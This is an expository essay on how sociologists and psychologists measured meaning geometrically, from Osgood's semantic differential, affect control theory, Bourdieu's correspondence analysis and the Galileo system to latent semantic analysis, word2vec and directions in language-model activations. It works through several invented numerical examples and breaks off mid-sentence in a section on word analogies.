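# How sociologists measured concepts with geometry before large language models

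## How words become vectors and how directions are measured

Measuring concepts with geometry means giving each word or idea a position in a space, so that distances and directions stand for relations of meaning. Researchers who study large language models now do this routinely when they search a model's internal numbers for a direction that separates French text from English or men from women. The practice is much older than the models. In the 1950s the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues had people place words on scales between opposites such as smooth and rough, and the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu later drew flat maps in which tastes and social positions lay near or far from one another. In *The Geometry of Culture* (2019), Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans discussed both as related to their own method, which they used to trace the meanings of social class through millions of digitised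 books.

In this work, a concept can be a point or a direction. A thing such as tennis becomes a point, and a quality that people use to tell things apart, such as wealth, becomes a direction. The position of tennis along the wealth direction measures how rich or poor the game seems. On a rating scale, the numbers come from the people who fill in the questionnaire. With a corpus (a collection of texts), they come from word counts, so researchers need some reason to believe that the counts carry meaning.

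### Counting the company a word keeps

Words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, an idea linguists call the distributional hypothesis. *Cultural Cartography with Word Embeddings* (Stoltz and Taylor 2020), a guide for sociologists, traces it to Zellig Harris, who wrote in 1954 that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution", and to J. R. Firth, who gave the famous version in 1957: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps!" Harris claimed only a correlation, and whether shared context amounts to shared meaning is a separate dispute.

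Researchers can turn a corpus into a table of counts, with one row for each word and one column for each context. The context can be a whole document or another word that appears within a window of, say, five words on either side. Each cell holds the number of times the row's word occurred in the column's context, and words with similar rows are treated as similar. In an example from Kozlowski and colleagues, "doctor" and "lawyer" end up close together if both appear near "work" and "office", even if they never appear together. Wide windows tend to group words by topic, such as "dog" with "bark" and "leash", while narrow windows tend to group words that can play the same role in a sentence, such as "poodle" and "Rottweiler".

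In the raw table, each row has as many entries as the vocabulary has words, and most of them are zero. A bigger problem, as Stoltz and Taylor point out, is that two words count as similar only to the extent that they share exactly the same neighbours. If "physician" often appears near "hospital" and "doctor" often appears near "clinic", the table shows no similarity between them, because "hospital" and "clinic" are separate columns. The usual solution is to compress the table into far fewer columns, which merges similar contexts.

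### Latent semantic analysis

Specialists in information retrieval did this for a practical purpose. Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues (1990), in *Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis*, wanted a search system that would find documents on the right subject even when the searcher's words differed from the author's. They differ often: two people choose the same main keyword for a single well-known object less than 20% of the time. The team worked with collections of 1,000 to 2,000 abstracts and 5,000 to 7,000 index terms, and applied singular value decomposition to the table of terms and documents. This is a standard operation of linear algebra that rewrites any table M as a product of three others:

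M = U Σ Vᵀ

U has a row for each word and V has a row for each document. Σ holds weights in descending order, one for each pattern of association in the table. Multiplying only the d largest weights with the matching columns of U and V gives the closest approximation to M, in squared error, that d dimensions allow. Deerwester and colleagues kept about 100. Each word and each document thus became a list of about 100 numbers in the same space, and the cosine of the angle between two lists measured their similarity.

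Reducing the number of dimensions can improve a search because it keeps the large patterns in word use and discards the small ones. Suppose that "access" and "retrieval" each occur in 100 documents, and that 95 of the documents with "access" also contain "retrieval". The absence of "retrieval" from the other five looks like an accident of wording, so a search for "retrieval" should return them too. After the reduction it can, because a word can lie close to a document that doesn't contain it. Although the method is called "semantic", its inventors explain in a footnote that by "semantic structure" they mean only the correlations in how words appear across documents.

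The psychologists Landauer and Dumais (1997) made a bolder claim for the same mathematics. *A Solution to Plato's Problem* applied latent semantic analysis, with around 300 dimensions, to a large body of text and tested the resulting model on multiple-choice synonym questions. The model's score improved per paragraph of text at roughly the rate of schoolchildren who learn words by reading. Most of the improvement came from indirect inference, and little from words that had occurred together. A cautious reading is that statistics about word usage contain much of the information needed for a vocabulary test. Landauer and Dumais also suggested that people might learn meanings by a similar mechanism, though they conceded that a model can solve the same problem from the same data in a different way.

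### word2vec and the table behind it

Whole documents are coarse contexts, and singular value decomposition becomes slow on very large tables. The word2vec software, which a team at Google released in 2013, learns a list of numbers (a vector) for each word from the contexts in which the word appears. It moves a small window through the corpus and adjusts the vectors as it goes, without building the table. The resulting vectors are called word embeddings.

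The version that matters here is the skip-gram model, which Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) refined in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*. Each word has two vectors, **w** for its role at the centre of the window and **c** for its role as a neighbour. The model gives the probability of a neighbour, given the central word, as

P(c | w) = exp(**w** · **c**) / Σ exp(**w** · **c′**)

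Here **w** · **c** is the dot product (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results), and the sum runs over every possible neighbour **c′**. Training adjusts the vectors to make the average logarithm of this probability, over all the pairs in the corpus, as large as possible. With a vocabulary of 100,000 to 10 million words, the sum makes every training step require a lot of computation.

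Negative sampling replaces the sum with an easier task, that of telling a real pair from a fake one. For each pair that occurs in the corpus, the program draws k random words n₁ to nₖ and adjusts the vectors to increase

log σ(**w** · **c**) + log σ(−**w** · **n₁**) + … + log σ(−**w** · **nₖ**), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The first term moves a word's vector towards that of its real neighbour, and the others move it away from those of the random words. Mikolov and colleagues found values of k from 5 to 20 useful for small corpora and values as low as 2 to 5 enough for large ones. Goldberg and Levy (2014) explain in *word2vec Explained* that the random words are necessary. Without them, the program could give every word and every context the same vector, with a dot product of about 40, and score almost perfectly without learning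 anything about any word. Goldberg and Levy also wrote that they "don't really know" why the procedure produces good vectors.

Later that year they had part of an answer. In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), Levy and Goldberg collected every term of the objective in which a given word w and context c meet. Write #(w,c) for the number of times the pair occurs in the corpus, #(w) and #(c) for the totals of each, and N for the number of all pairs. The pair turns up #(w,c) times as a real one. If the program draws its random words in proportion to their frequency, the pair also turns up about k · #(w) · #(c) / N times as a fake. With x for the dot product **w** · **c**, its share of the objective is therefore

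#(w,c) · log σ(x) + k · (#(w) · #(c) / N) · log σ(−x)

This is largest where its derivative is zero, which happens at

**w** · **c** = log( #(w,c) · N / (#(w) · #(c)) ) − log k

The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information of the pair, a measure of association that language researchers already used widely. It compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance. Suppose that in a corpus with a million pairs, "tennis" is the central word in 1,000 and "club" is the neighbour in 2,000. Chance alone would bring them together twice. If they meet 20 times, the ratio is 10, its natural logarithm is 2.3, and with k = 5 the target dot product is 2.3 − 1.6 = 0.7. So skip-gram with negative sampling implicitly splits a table of associations into a short vector for each row and a short vector for each column, as latent semantic analysis does explicitly.

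The equation holds exactly only if the vectors have enough dimensions for each dot product to take its value independently of the others. According to *InfiniteWalk* (2020), a paper on network embeddings, the proof requires as many dimensions as there are words or contexts, though later work relaxes the assumptions. In Levy and Goldberg's experiments on the English Wikipedia, the embeddings had between 100 and 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 189,533 words, so they could only approximate the equation. With one fake pair per real pair, the trained vectors missed the best possible value of the objective by 31.4% at 100 dimensions and by 7.4% at 1,000. Skip-gram gives more weight to frequent pairs, whereas singular value decomposition weights all cells of the table equally. Decomposing a closely related table worked at least as well as skip-gram on word-similarity tests but worse on analogy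 questions, and Levy and Goldberg conjectured that the difference in weighting explained the worse analogy results. A word embedding is therefore a lossy summary of an association table, and two summaries of the same corpus can lose different information.

Word2vec is related to correspondence analysis, the method Bourdieu used to make his maps. Correspondence analysis turns a table of counts into a map in which rows and columns with similar profiles lie close together. Qi, Bagheri and colleagues (2024), in *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings*, show that it factorises the ratio inside the logarithm above, minus one. For a pair that occurs 10% more often than chance, the ratio minus one is 0.10 and the logarithm is 0.095. For a pair that occurs ten times as often as chance, they are 9 and 2.3, so a few extreme cells can affect a correspondence analysis much more than a method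 that uses the logarithm. When Qi and colleagues took square roots or fourth roots of the counts first, correspondence analysis did slightly better overall on word-similarity tests than the standard methods based on pointwise mutual information.

### Cosine, semantic axis and projection

Once words are vectors, the common measure of likeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two of them:

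cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

where |**a**| is the length of **a**. The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Length drops out. Kozlowski and colleagues rescale every word vector to length 1 before they start, which puts all the words on the surface of a sphere with hundreds of dimensions.

Cosine similarity shows how near "tennis" is to "rich". It does not yet show where tennis stands between rich and poor, and for that one needs a direction. Subtract the vector for "poor" from the vector for "rich", and the result is an arrow that leads from one to the other. (The well-known sum in which king − man + woman lands near queen uses an arrow of this kind for gender.) A single pair brings its own quirks, since "poor" can also mean bad or pitiable. Kozlowski and colleagues therefore average over several pairs,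 among them affluence and poverty, priceless and worthless, prosperous and bankrupt. With positive words **p₁** to **pₙ** and their opposites **q₁** to **qₙ**, the semantic axis is

**a** = ( (**p₁** − **q₁**) + … + (**pₙ** − **qₙ**) ) / n

and the projection of a word **w** is its cosine with that axis, cos(**w**, **a**). They call the axis a cultural dimension.

A two-dimensional example with made-up coordinates can be worked by hand. All five vectors have length 1. Let rich be (0.8, 0.6) and poor be (−0.6, 0.8). Subtracting poor from rich gives the axis, (1.4, −0.2), whose length is the square root of 2, or about 1.41. The dot product of tennis, at (1, 0), with the axis is 1.4, and dividing that by the axis's length gives a projection of 0.99. The other projections are calculated the same way.

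| Word | Coordinates | Cosine with rich | Cosine with poor | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tennis | (1, 0) | 0.80 | −0.60 | 0.99 |
| jazz | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| boxing | (0, 1) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.14 |
| rich | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| poor | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.00 | 1.00 | −0.71 |

Jazz is closer to "rich" than tennis is, but tennis projects further towards the rich end because the projection also depends on how far a word is from "poor". Tennis projects even further than the word "rich". Boxing projects close to zero but is strongly associated with both "rich" and "poor". A word can therefore have a middling score either because it has no class associations or because it has many that cancel out.

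The same calculation can compare two axes. If the cosine between a class axis and a gender axis is near zero, Kozlowski and colleagues take the two distinctions to be unrelated in the corpus. A cosine clearly different from zero suggests that texts about wealth also tend to be about men, or about women.

Principal components analysis also produces directions, but the analyst does not choose them beforehand. If the words are a cloud of points, the first component is the line along which the points are most spread out, the second is the line of greatest spread at a right angle to the first, and so on. (This is the same as subtracting each column's average from the table and then taking a singular value decomposition.) Researchers often keep the first two components and plot the words in two dimensions. Mikolov and colleagues did this with 1,000-dimensional vectors for countries and their capitals,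 and the relation between country and capital was visible in the plot even though the training had included no information about what a capital is. The analyst has to work out what a principal component means after computing it, whereas the meaning of a semantic axis is set at the start by the opposed words the analyst chooses.

### From word embeddings to activations

A word embedding holds one vector for each word in the vocabulary, so "bank" has the same vector whether it means the side of a river or a lender. A large language model also starts with a fixed vector for each word or piece of a word, but then passes it through a stack of layers, each of which revises it based on the surrounding text. The vector at a given layer, as the model processes a text, is called an activation. Because each occurrence of a word has a separate activation at every layer, a researcher who wants a vector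 for "tennis" must choose a sentence, a position in it and a layer, or some way to average over them.

The last step of a large language model's computation still has the form of the skip-gram formula, with the entire text so far in place of the single central word. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write the probability of the next word y after a text x as proportional to exp(**λ**(x) · **γ**(y)), where **λ**(x) is the model's final vector for x and **γ**(y) is a fixed vector for the candidate word y.

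The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that language models encode many concepts as directions in such spaces. Park and colleagues distinguish three versions of it. In the first, the differences between paired words, such as woman and man or queen and king, all point the same way, which a semantic axis also assumes. In the second, a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation is enough to predict a concept, such as whether the next word will be French. In the third, called steering, adding a vector to the activations can change the output from English to French while its other properties stay the same. Park and colleagues prove that, under their definitions, a direction among the word vectors **γ** yields the prediction and a matching direction among the text vectors **λ** yields the steering. They found such directions for a variety of concepts in LLaMA-2, a model with 7 billion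 parameters.

They also raise a difficulty for anyone who measures angles. Training depends only on dot products between text vectors and word vectors, and many different arrangements of the words give the same dot products. The same problem applies to skip-gram. In the toy example, multiplying every word's vertical coordinate by three and dividing every context vector's by three leaves all the predictions unchanged, but moves jazz from 0.48 to −0.16 on the axis from poor to rich. The training objective doesn't favour either figure, so the case for trusting a cosine has to rest on a comparison with human ratings or on a further principle.

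Park and colleagues choose the measure of angle under which concepts that can vary independently, such as language and gender, are at right angles, and they estimate it from the spread of the model's own word vectors. This suits an engineer who wants to change one concept without changing the others, but it would suit Kozlowski and colleagues less well, because they wanted to discover the angle between class and gender. A rich person can be a man or a woman, so the two concepts would count as independent, and the angle between them would be 90 degrees by definition.

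## Rating scales and maps of social space, 1950s to 1990s

In *The Measurement of Meaning*, the University of Illinois psychologists Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum (1957) described a way to represent a word's meaning as a point in space. They set the axes at right angles and used students' pencil-and-paper ratings to place the words. Within a decade, a sociologist had adopted their three main axes. Other sociologists built their spaces from survey answers or from people's estimates of how far apart two ideas are.

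### The semantic differential

When asked what POLITICIAN means, a talkative person may describe a hearty fellow who can't be trusted, while someone else may say only a word or two. There is no obvious way to calculate how far apart their answers are. In a taste test of ice cream, Osgood and colleagues found that most people said "creamy", "tasty" and little else, but the same people quickly filled in a form that supplied the words. They therefore decided to supply the words, as in a game of Twenty Questions.

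In the semantic differential, a respondent rates a concept, such as FATHER, on a list of scales between opposites, such as happy–sad, hard–soft and slow–fast. Each scale has seven positions. The middle one means neither or both, and the three on each side mean, moving outward, "slightly", "quite" and "extremely". If the positions are numbered from −3 to +3, the ratings form a list of numbers that locates the concept as a point in a space.

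Osgood's semantic differential grew out of research on music. At Dartmouth College he had worked with Theodore Karwoski and Henry Odbert on people who see shapes or colours when they hear sounds. When a tone grew louder and then softer, one person drew a form that thickened and thinned, and another reported a little car that came nearer and then went away. Students who did not usually see such images made similar matches. In a group of 100, 96% paired "loud" with "large". Osgood concluded that a metaphor lines up one scale of experience with another.

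He then applied the idea to social stereotypes. While the United States was gradually entering the Second World War, he and Ross Stagner had successive groups of people rate PACIFIST, RUSSIAN and DICTATOR to track how the stereotypes changed. The scales overlapped heavily. Ratings on fair–unfair, kind–cruel, honest–dishonest and even Christian–anti-Christian correlated at 0.90 or more, which raised the question of how many separate scales people really use.

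To answer it, Osgood and colleagues needed a set of scales that they had not chosen by intuition. They read 40 nouns to about 200 students, who wrote down the first adjective that came to mind for each. "Good" and "bad" came up more than twice as often as any other adjective. From the most frequent answers, with a few additions, the team made 50 pairs of opposites. Another 100 students rated 20 concepts, including LADY, BOULDER, SIN and TORNADO, on every scale. From the 100,000 ratings, the team calculated the correlation between each pair of scales. They then used factor analysis, a relative of principal components analysis, to look for a small number of underlying dimensions that could account for the correlations.

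| Factor | Some of the scales that define it | Share of all variance in the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | good–bad, nice–awful, beautiful–ugly | 33.8% |
| Potency | large–small, strong–weak, heavy–light | 7.6% |
| Activity | fast–slow, active–passive | 6.2% |

The three factors in the table accounted for almost half of the variance. A fourth accounted for less than 2%, and the researchers could not interpret it. Some of evaluation's lead over the other two factors must come from the choice of scales, since nearly half of the 50 most frequent adjectives were words of praise or blame. Osgood and colleagues were aware of this, and wrote of factor analysis that "you only can get out what you put in".

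They also worried that the 20 concepts had shaped the result, so they ran a second study without concepts. In each of 1,225 items, forty students saw two pairs of opposites, for instance SHARP–dull and relaxed–tense, and circled the word in the second pair that went best with the capitalised one. The evaluation factors from the two studies had a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.68 for activity and only 0.45 for potency. These figures are somewhat high because the team had rotated the axes of the second study to resemble those of the first as closely as possible.

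### Distance as difference in meaning

Three factors let researchers describe a concept with three numbers, each an average over the scales that belong to one factor. Here are some scores from a single respondent.

| Concept | Evaluation | Potency | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUICKSAND | −3 | 3 | −3 |
| WHITE ROSE BUDS | 3 | −3 | −3 |
| HERO | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SUCCESS | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| VIRILITY | 2 | 3 | 2 |

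Osgood and colleagues took the difference in meaning between two concepts to be the ordinary straight-line distance between their points:

D = √( d₁² + d₂² + … + dₖ² )

where d₁ to dₖ are the differences on each of the k scales or factors. Quicksand and white rose buds differ by 6 on evaluation, by 6 on potency and not at all on activity, so D is the square root of 72, or 8.49. Hero and success are 1.41 apart. Success and virility occupy the same point, although on the full set of 20 scales this respondent had separated them by 3.87. To look at such distances all at once, the team built models from small rubber balls and wooden dowels.

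They rejected the correlation coefficient as a measure of similarity, because it ignores how high or low a profile lies. If LOVE, AFFECTION and HATE rise and fall in the same way from scale to scale, they all correlate perfectly, even if the ratings for hate lie far below the others. For a related reason, the choice of D also separates the semantic differential from most later work with word embeddings. Osgood's group treated a concept's direction from the neutral centre as the quality of its meaning and its distance from the centre as the intensity. A concept rated 1 on all three factors has a cosine of 1 with HERO, but it lies 3.46 away, because the respondent feels the same things about it more weakly. Cosine similarity would treat the two as identical. (Whether the length of a word vector measures anything like intensity is another matter.)

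The formula assumes that the steps on each scale are equal and that the axes are independent. Osgood and colleagues had evidence for equal steps, but independence was harder to defend because the relations between scales changed with the concept being judged. Evaluative scales were the least stable, since what counts as good depends on what is being judged. For very emotional concepts, nearly all the scales could merge into one. So a distance of 4 between two kinds of food might not mean the same as a distance of 4 between two politicians.

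### Why the factors capture feeling

On these scales "hero" and "success" have nearly the same profile, and so do "nurse" and "sincere". The words in each pair differ in meaning, so the scales leave something out. Some readers of the early work said that it measured emotional reactions to words and that "meaning" was the wrong name for these reactions. Osgood and colleagues replied with the case of a boy who is colour-blind and allergic to apples. He learns to use "apple" and "red" for the same things as his father does, but apples taste horrible to him and he would rate them quite differently. People can agree on what a word refers to and still disagree about almost everything the scales record. Osgood and colleagues thus defended the scales as a measure of people's reactions but conceded that they do not show what a word refers to.

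Osgood (1968), in *Interpersonal Verbs and Interpersonal Behavior*, explained how the procedure causes this. Respondents have to rate every concept on every scale. Hot–cold applies literally to FIRE or RIVER, but most of the hundred or so concepts in a typical study are like DEFEAT and POWER, to which it applies only metaphorically. Respondents then rate by feeling, so "hot" comes to mean active, "hard" strong, and "sweet" good. As a result, the scales cluster around the three factors, and finer distinctions disappear from the analysis.

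Jorma Kuusinen, a visiting colleague from Finland, tested part of this with ratings of personality concepts on about 60 scales. Evaluation alone accounted for 52% of the variance in these ratings. He estimated how much of each correlation between scales came from the three factors, subtracted it and ran the factor analysis again. Six new factors appeared, none larger than about 19%. Osgood gave them names such as trustworthiness, rationality, tolerance and sociability. The same treatment of American ratings produced factors for temperature and usefulness. The method never produced the distinctions that linguists consider basic, such as animate and inanimate or abstract and concrete.

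Osgood also kept a notebook of his own slips of the tongue. In one, he asked for the pliers when he wanted the nail-clippers. He mixed up words for things that were similar in kind and function, and his errors were unrelated to the three factors.

None of this makes evaluation, potency and activity an artefact. By 1968 researchers had repeated the analysis in some twenty language communities and had regularly found the same three factors. *Cross-cultural universals of affective meaning* (Osgood, May and Miron 1975) brought the evidence together. But the procedure helps to explain why the factors are so prominent. People had to rate things as different as a tornado and their mother on the same scales, and these three dimensions still apply to both.

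*An atlas of semantic profiles for 360 words* (Jenkins, Russell and Suci, 1958) reports each word's average rating on each of 20 scales, with 30 students contributing to each average. Sociologists still use these 7,200 averages as a human benchmark for word embeddings and language models.

### Affect control theory

The sociologist David Heise took up the three factors. *Semantic Differential Profiles for 1,000 Most Frequent English Words* (Heise, 1965) added to the available ratings, and over the following years he developed affect control theory, a mathematical account of how people respond to social events. According to *The Theory*, a page on the website devoted to his work, it has three parts: ratings of social concepts on the three factors, equations for how an event changes people's impressions, and a model of how people act to preserve the original meanings.

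Osgood's group defined the cultural meaning of a concept as its average position across respondents, and treated the scatter around that average as a sign of how consistent the meaning was. Heise went further in *Affect Control Theory and Impression Formation* (2000), an encyclopedia article, where he says that as few as thirty raters can be enough because each answer is a passing reading of one sentiment that the whole group shares. Ratings do differ between groups. College students in the United States and Canada rated powerful authorities such as employers as good, while German students rated authorities as bad. But averaging hides disagreement within a group. If half the respondents admired employers and the other half detested them, the average would match neither view.

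An event has an actor, a behaviour and a person on the receiving end, and each has a lasting position on the three factors. It also has a momentary position, which is how it seems in the light of the event. The theory calls the gap between the two deflection:

deflection = (f₁ − t₁)² + (f₂ − t₂)² + … + (f₉ − t₉)²

where f₁ to f₉ are the lasting ratings (three factors for each of the three elements) and t₁ to t₉ are the momentary ones. This is Osgood's D, squared, between each element and its own displaced position, added up over the event.

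Suppose that a doctor insults a patient. Researchers estimate the momentary ratings from equations fitted to many events that people have judged. The real equations have many terms, but a simplified one with invented weights shows how they work:

doctor's momentary goodness = 0.4 × (doctor) + 0.5 × (behaviour) + 0.1 × (behaviour) × (patient)

Every quantity in brackets is a lasting evaluation. The last term allows for the fact that it looks worse to harm a good person than a bad one. If "doctor" has a rating of 2.5, "insult" −2.5 and "patient" 1, the result is 1 − 1.25 − 0.25 = −0.5. The doctor has dropped from 2.5 to −0.5, which contributes 3² = 9 to the deflection. With equally invented figures for the rest, the whole event looks like this:

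| | Lasting ratings (E, P, A) | Momentary ratings (E, P, A) | Squared gaps, added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 2.5, 2.5, 0.5 | −0.5, 1.5, 1.0 | 10.25 |
| insult | −2.5, 0.0, 1.5 | −2.0, 0.5, 1.0 | 0.75 |
| patient | 1.0, −1.5, −1.0 | 0.5, −2.0, −1.0 | 0.50 |

The total is 11.5, mostly from the drop in the doctor's goodness rating. If the doctor comforts the patient instead, and "comfort" has a rating of 2.5, the same equation gives 1 + 1.25 + 0.25 = 2.5, so the doctor's goodness rating stays at 2.5.

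Events with high deflection seem strange or unlikely to people, and the theory predicts that they will try to reduce the deflection. The doctor may apologise, since a kind act would move the impression of him back towards the lasting one. If he does nothing like this, onlookers may relabel him as a quack. Heise's computer program, Interact, calculates which acts or labels would reduce the deflection most.

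For Heise, position in the space matters because people act to maintain it. This claim is stronger than Osgood's, and researchers can test it against what people do or expect. But it shares Osgood's problem with reference. Two occupations with the same three ratings get the same predictions, whatever the work consists of, so a researcher needs other knowledge to exclude acts that don't belong in a surgery or a courtroom.

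### Bourdieu's maps of taste

In *Distinction*, first published in French in 1979, Bourdieu (1984) used surveys of what French people in different occupations liked to hear, eat and have in their homes, rather than ratings of words. He used correspondence analysis to analyse tables of how many people in each group gave each answer. The method is closely related to the chi-square test, as the research site Politika notes, and takes its measure of distance from that test.

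An invented table shows the steps. Each person chooses a favourite from three pieces of music that Bourdieu asked about.

| | *Well-Tempered Clavier* | *Rhapsody in Blue* | *Blue Danube* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| Shopkeepers | 10 | 30 | 60 | 100 |
| Workers | 10 | 20 | 70 | 100 |
| All | 60 | 90 | 150 | 300 |

First, divide each row by its total, so that a group becomes a profile of shares and its size no longer matters. Teachers have the profile 0.4, 0.4, 0.2. Then compare two profiles column by column, square the differences and divide each square by the column's share of all answers:

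d² = (a₁ − b₁)² / c₁ + (a₂ − b₂)² / c₂ + …

where a and b are the two profiles and c₁, c₂ and so on are the shares of the columns (here 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5). Between shopkeepers and workers this gives 0 + 0.01/0.3 + 0.01/0.5 = 0.053, so the distance is 0.23. Teachers are 0.90 from shopkeepers and 1.04 from workers. Because of the division, a difference of ten percentage points counts for more on a piece that few people choose than on one that is popular. Rare tastes separate people more than common ones do, which suits a theory about distinction.

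Last, the analyst looks for the axes of greatest spread, as in principal components analysis. In the toy table, the first axis runs from teachers at one end to workers at the other, with shopkeepers close to the workers, and accounts for about 98% of the spread. A real table needs many more axes, and a printed map shows only two. The same calculation places the columns, so groups and pieces of music can appear on one map. The formula defines distances only between two groups or between two pieces of music, although a reader of the map will naturally also see a distance between teachers and the *Well-Tempered Clavier*.

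*The Geometric Analysis of Questionnaires*, a paper on Bourdieu's statistics, notes that he also applied the technique to tables with one row per person and one column per possible answer. This produces a cloud of individuals and a matching cloud of answers, and *Distinction* prints both for the tastes of the dominant class. Unlike cluster analysis, the method places people along continuous axes rather than sorting them into groups (Hückstädt 2023, *Correspondence Analysis*). Bourdieu interpreted each axis from the occupations and tastes at its two ends.

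Bourdieu read the dimensions as kinds and amounts of capital. As the sociologist Atkinson summarises the model, the main dimension of French society is the total volume of people's capital, whether money, command of respected culture or connections. The second is its composition, which runs from mostly economic to mostly cultural. A factory owner and a professor may have equal total capital but be far apart on this second dimension. The third is change over time, since two people in the same position may have risen or fallen to it. In this scheme, a taste gets its social meaning from its position relative to other tastes, so the *Blue Danube* counts as common because of that position and not because of the music itself.

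Bourdieu's famous diagram, which lays a space of lifestyles over a space of social positions, is supported by less evidence than it suggests. He assembled it from several partial analyses. He ran correspondence analyses on the bourgeoisie and on the petite bourgeoisie, but never on French society as a whole, so he did not use the method to test his central claim that the two spaces have the same structure. Later researchers have applied the theory to wider samples. For example, *Cultural capital today*, by Prieur, Rosenlund and Skjott-Larsen, uses correspondence analysis on Danish survey data to reassess the volume and composition of capital as the main lines of division.

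The sociologist Michèle Lamont argued that Bourdieu had exaggerated the importance of culture and money and greatly underestimated that of morals. For a study published in 1992, she asked 160 upper-middle-class men in France and the United States what sort of people they felt superior or inferior to, and many talked about honesty, hard work and personal integrity. Kozlowski and colleagues, who use morality as one of the axes in their own study, cite her finding that Americans combine moral and economic distinctions when they judge their neighbours, their friends and themselves.

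Lamont's objection applies to any map of this kind. An axis can appear only if the table has columns that differ along it. A survey with dozens of questions about music, food and furniture will yield a space organised by taste, however many people answer it. She let people bring up their own criteria in interviews, but these were harder to turn into coordinates than survey answers.

### The Galileo system

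Joseph Woelfel, who had trained as a sociologist, and Edward Fink tried to avoid choosing scales. In their Galileo system, set out in a 1980 book, respondents judge the distances between concepts directly. Researchers tell respondents that one pair of concepts is, say, 100 units apart, and respondents estimate how far apart other pairs are in the same units. Estimates have no upper limit, and a pair that seems identical gets 0. The forms are tedious, since fifteen concepts make 105 pairs, but researchers don't have to decide in advance whether dimensions such as potency or wealth matter.

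The researchers average the answers and use a computer to convert the distances into coordinates, much as one could reconstruct a map of a country from a table of distances between its towns. The computer squares the distances, subtracts row and column averages and finds the axes of greatest spread. These axes have no inherent meaning, since rotating the whole map leaves every distance unchanged. To get a direction for "good", the researchers have to include "good" among the concepts. A second survey some months later shows whether a concept has moved, and Woelfel and his colleagues hoped to describe such movements in terms of force and mass, as physicists do. One of them, George Barnett, proposed estimating a concept's mass from how often the word occurs.

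People's judgments often refused to fit. Suppose that respondents put "river" 10 units from "bank", "bank" 10 units from "money", and "river" 30 units from "money". On paper, a route through "bank" can't be shorter than the direct line. The algebra gives an answer all the same. Put "river" at −15 and "money" at 15 on a horizontal axis, and "bank" halfway between them at an unknown height y. Its distance to each must be 10, so

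15² + y² = 10², and therefore y² = −125

No ordinary number has a negative square, so the height of "bank" is an imaginary number, about 11.2 times the square root of −1. One can still recover all the distances by subtracting squares along this axis instead of adding them as on an ordinary axis. Here, 15² − 11.2² gives a squared distance of about 100.

Psychologists who found such axes usually discarded them, and often kept only the first two or three of the others. Woelfel and his colleagues kept them all. They objected that discarding an axis meant rejecting a measurement because it conflicted with a belief that mental space must be like ordinary physical space. Osgood himself had adopted Euclidean space only as the simplest starting hypothesis.

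The imaginary axes were harder to interpret. Barnett suggested that concepts have a size and that treating them as points was the error. A large circle can touch two small ones on opposite sides, so that its edge is at distance zero from both while they are a full diameter apart. These distances form the same impossible triangle. On this reading, "bank" is a broad concept, like the large circle. In the early 1980s Woelfel and Robert Prusek drew 32 sets of 4 to 20 circles, measured the distances between their edges and got non-Euclidean spaces. In most cases they could work out the sizes of the circles reasonably well from the imaginary part.

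Careless answers would also produce imaginary axes, because random errors break triangles too, but they can't be the whole explanation. Barnett and Rice (1985), in *Longitudinal non-Euclidean networks*, applied Galileo to American air traffic from 1968 to 1981 and to ten groups in a computer conference over 24 months, and concluded that both needed a curved, non-Euclidean space. Air traffic involves no respondents who could lose track of their units. A hub airport may have heavy traffic with two small cities that have almost none with each other, which breaks the triangle if heavy traffic counts as closeness. For concepts, researchers cannot tell from the distances alone whether a broken triangle comes from a word with two senses, a concept with a wide scope or a respondent who changed standards halfway through the form.

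### Networks of words

Questionnaires can reach only living people, so a historian of social class would need to measure meaning in texts. Osgood and colleagues already knew of this idea. They quote the linguist Martin Joos, who in 1950 defined the meaning of a unit of language as the probabilities of its occurring in context with all the other units, which is close to what a word embedding summarises. They set this approach aside, remarking that it "involves immense practical difficulties". Computers later removed many of those difficulties, and according to a note beneath Shackleton's blog post *Essence of meaning*, the semantic differential was one inspiration for latent semantic analysis.

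Sociologists began analysing texts through their work on networks. In 1994 John Mohr studied a 1907 directory of New York charities, which listed the kinds of people that each organisation helped. He measured the similarity of two categories of needy people, such as soldiers and mothers, by how similarly the organisations dealt with them. Two categories could be similar without appearing together, as words can in an embedding. Mohr could thus map how charities sorted the poor without interviewing anyone, but only as the directory described it, since the directory did not record what the charities did in practice.

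The sociologist Kathleen Carley mapped texts as networks, where each node is a concept and each link joins two concepts that the text relates to each other. Researchers can compare the maps of two authors or two periods to see which links one map lacks, or which word connects otherwise separate parts of a map. According to Kozlowski and colleagues, the links in later work usually record that two words occur near each other, which a computer can count without a human coder.

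Distance in such a network is the number of steps between two concepts, and Kozlowski and colleagues point out that in a very large corpus the pattern of links alone no longer separates close concepts from distant ones. A network also has no directions, so it can show that "opera" is linked to "rich" and to "women", but it offers no simple way to measure how upper-class or how feminine opera is, or to tell whether the two qualities go together across the whole vocabulary.

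## Word embeddings reach social science through studies of stereotypes, 2013 to 2018

Word embeddings have directions, which networks of words lacked. Engineers released word2vec in 2013 to improve language software, and one of their tests happened to involve gender. Within five years, other researchers had used the arithmetic from that test to measure stereotypes and had compared the results with reaction times, job statistics and old opinion surveys.

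### Word arithmetic and its missing answers

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and his colleagues at Google proposed to test embeddings with analogies. If man is to king as woman is to queen, then king − man + woman should land near "queen". Their test set contained grammatical analogies (car is to cars as table is to tables) and factual ones (Paris is to France as Tokyo is to Japan). For "a is to b as c is to d", the standard method picks the word d with the highest value of

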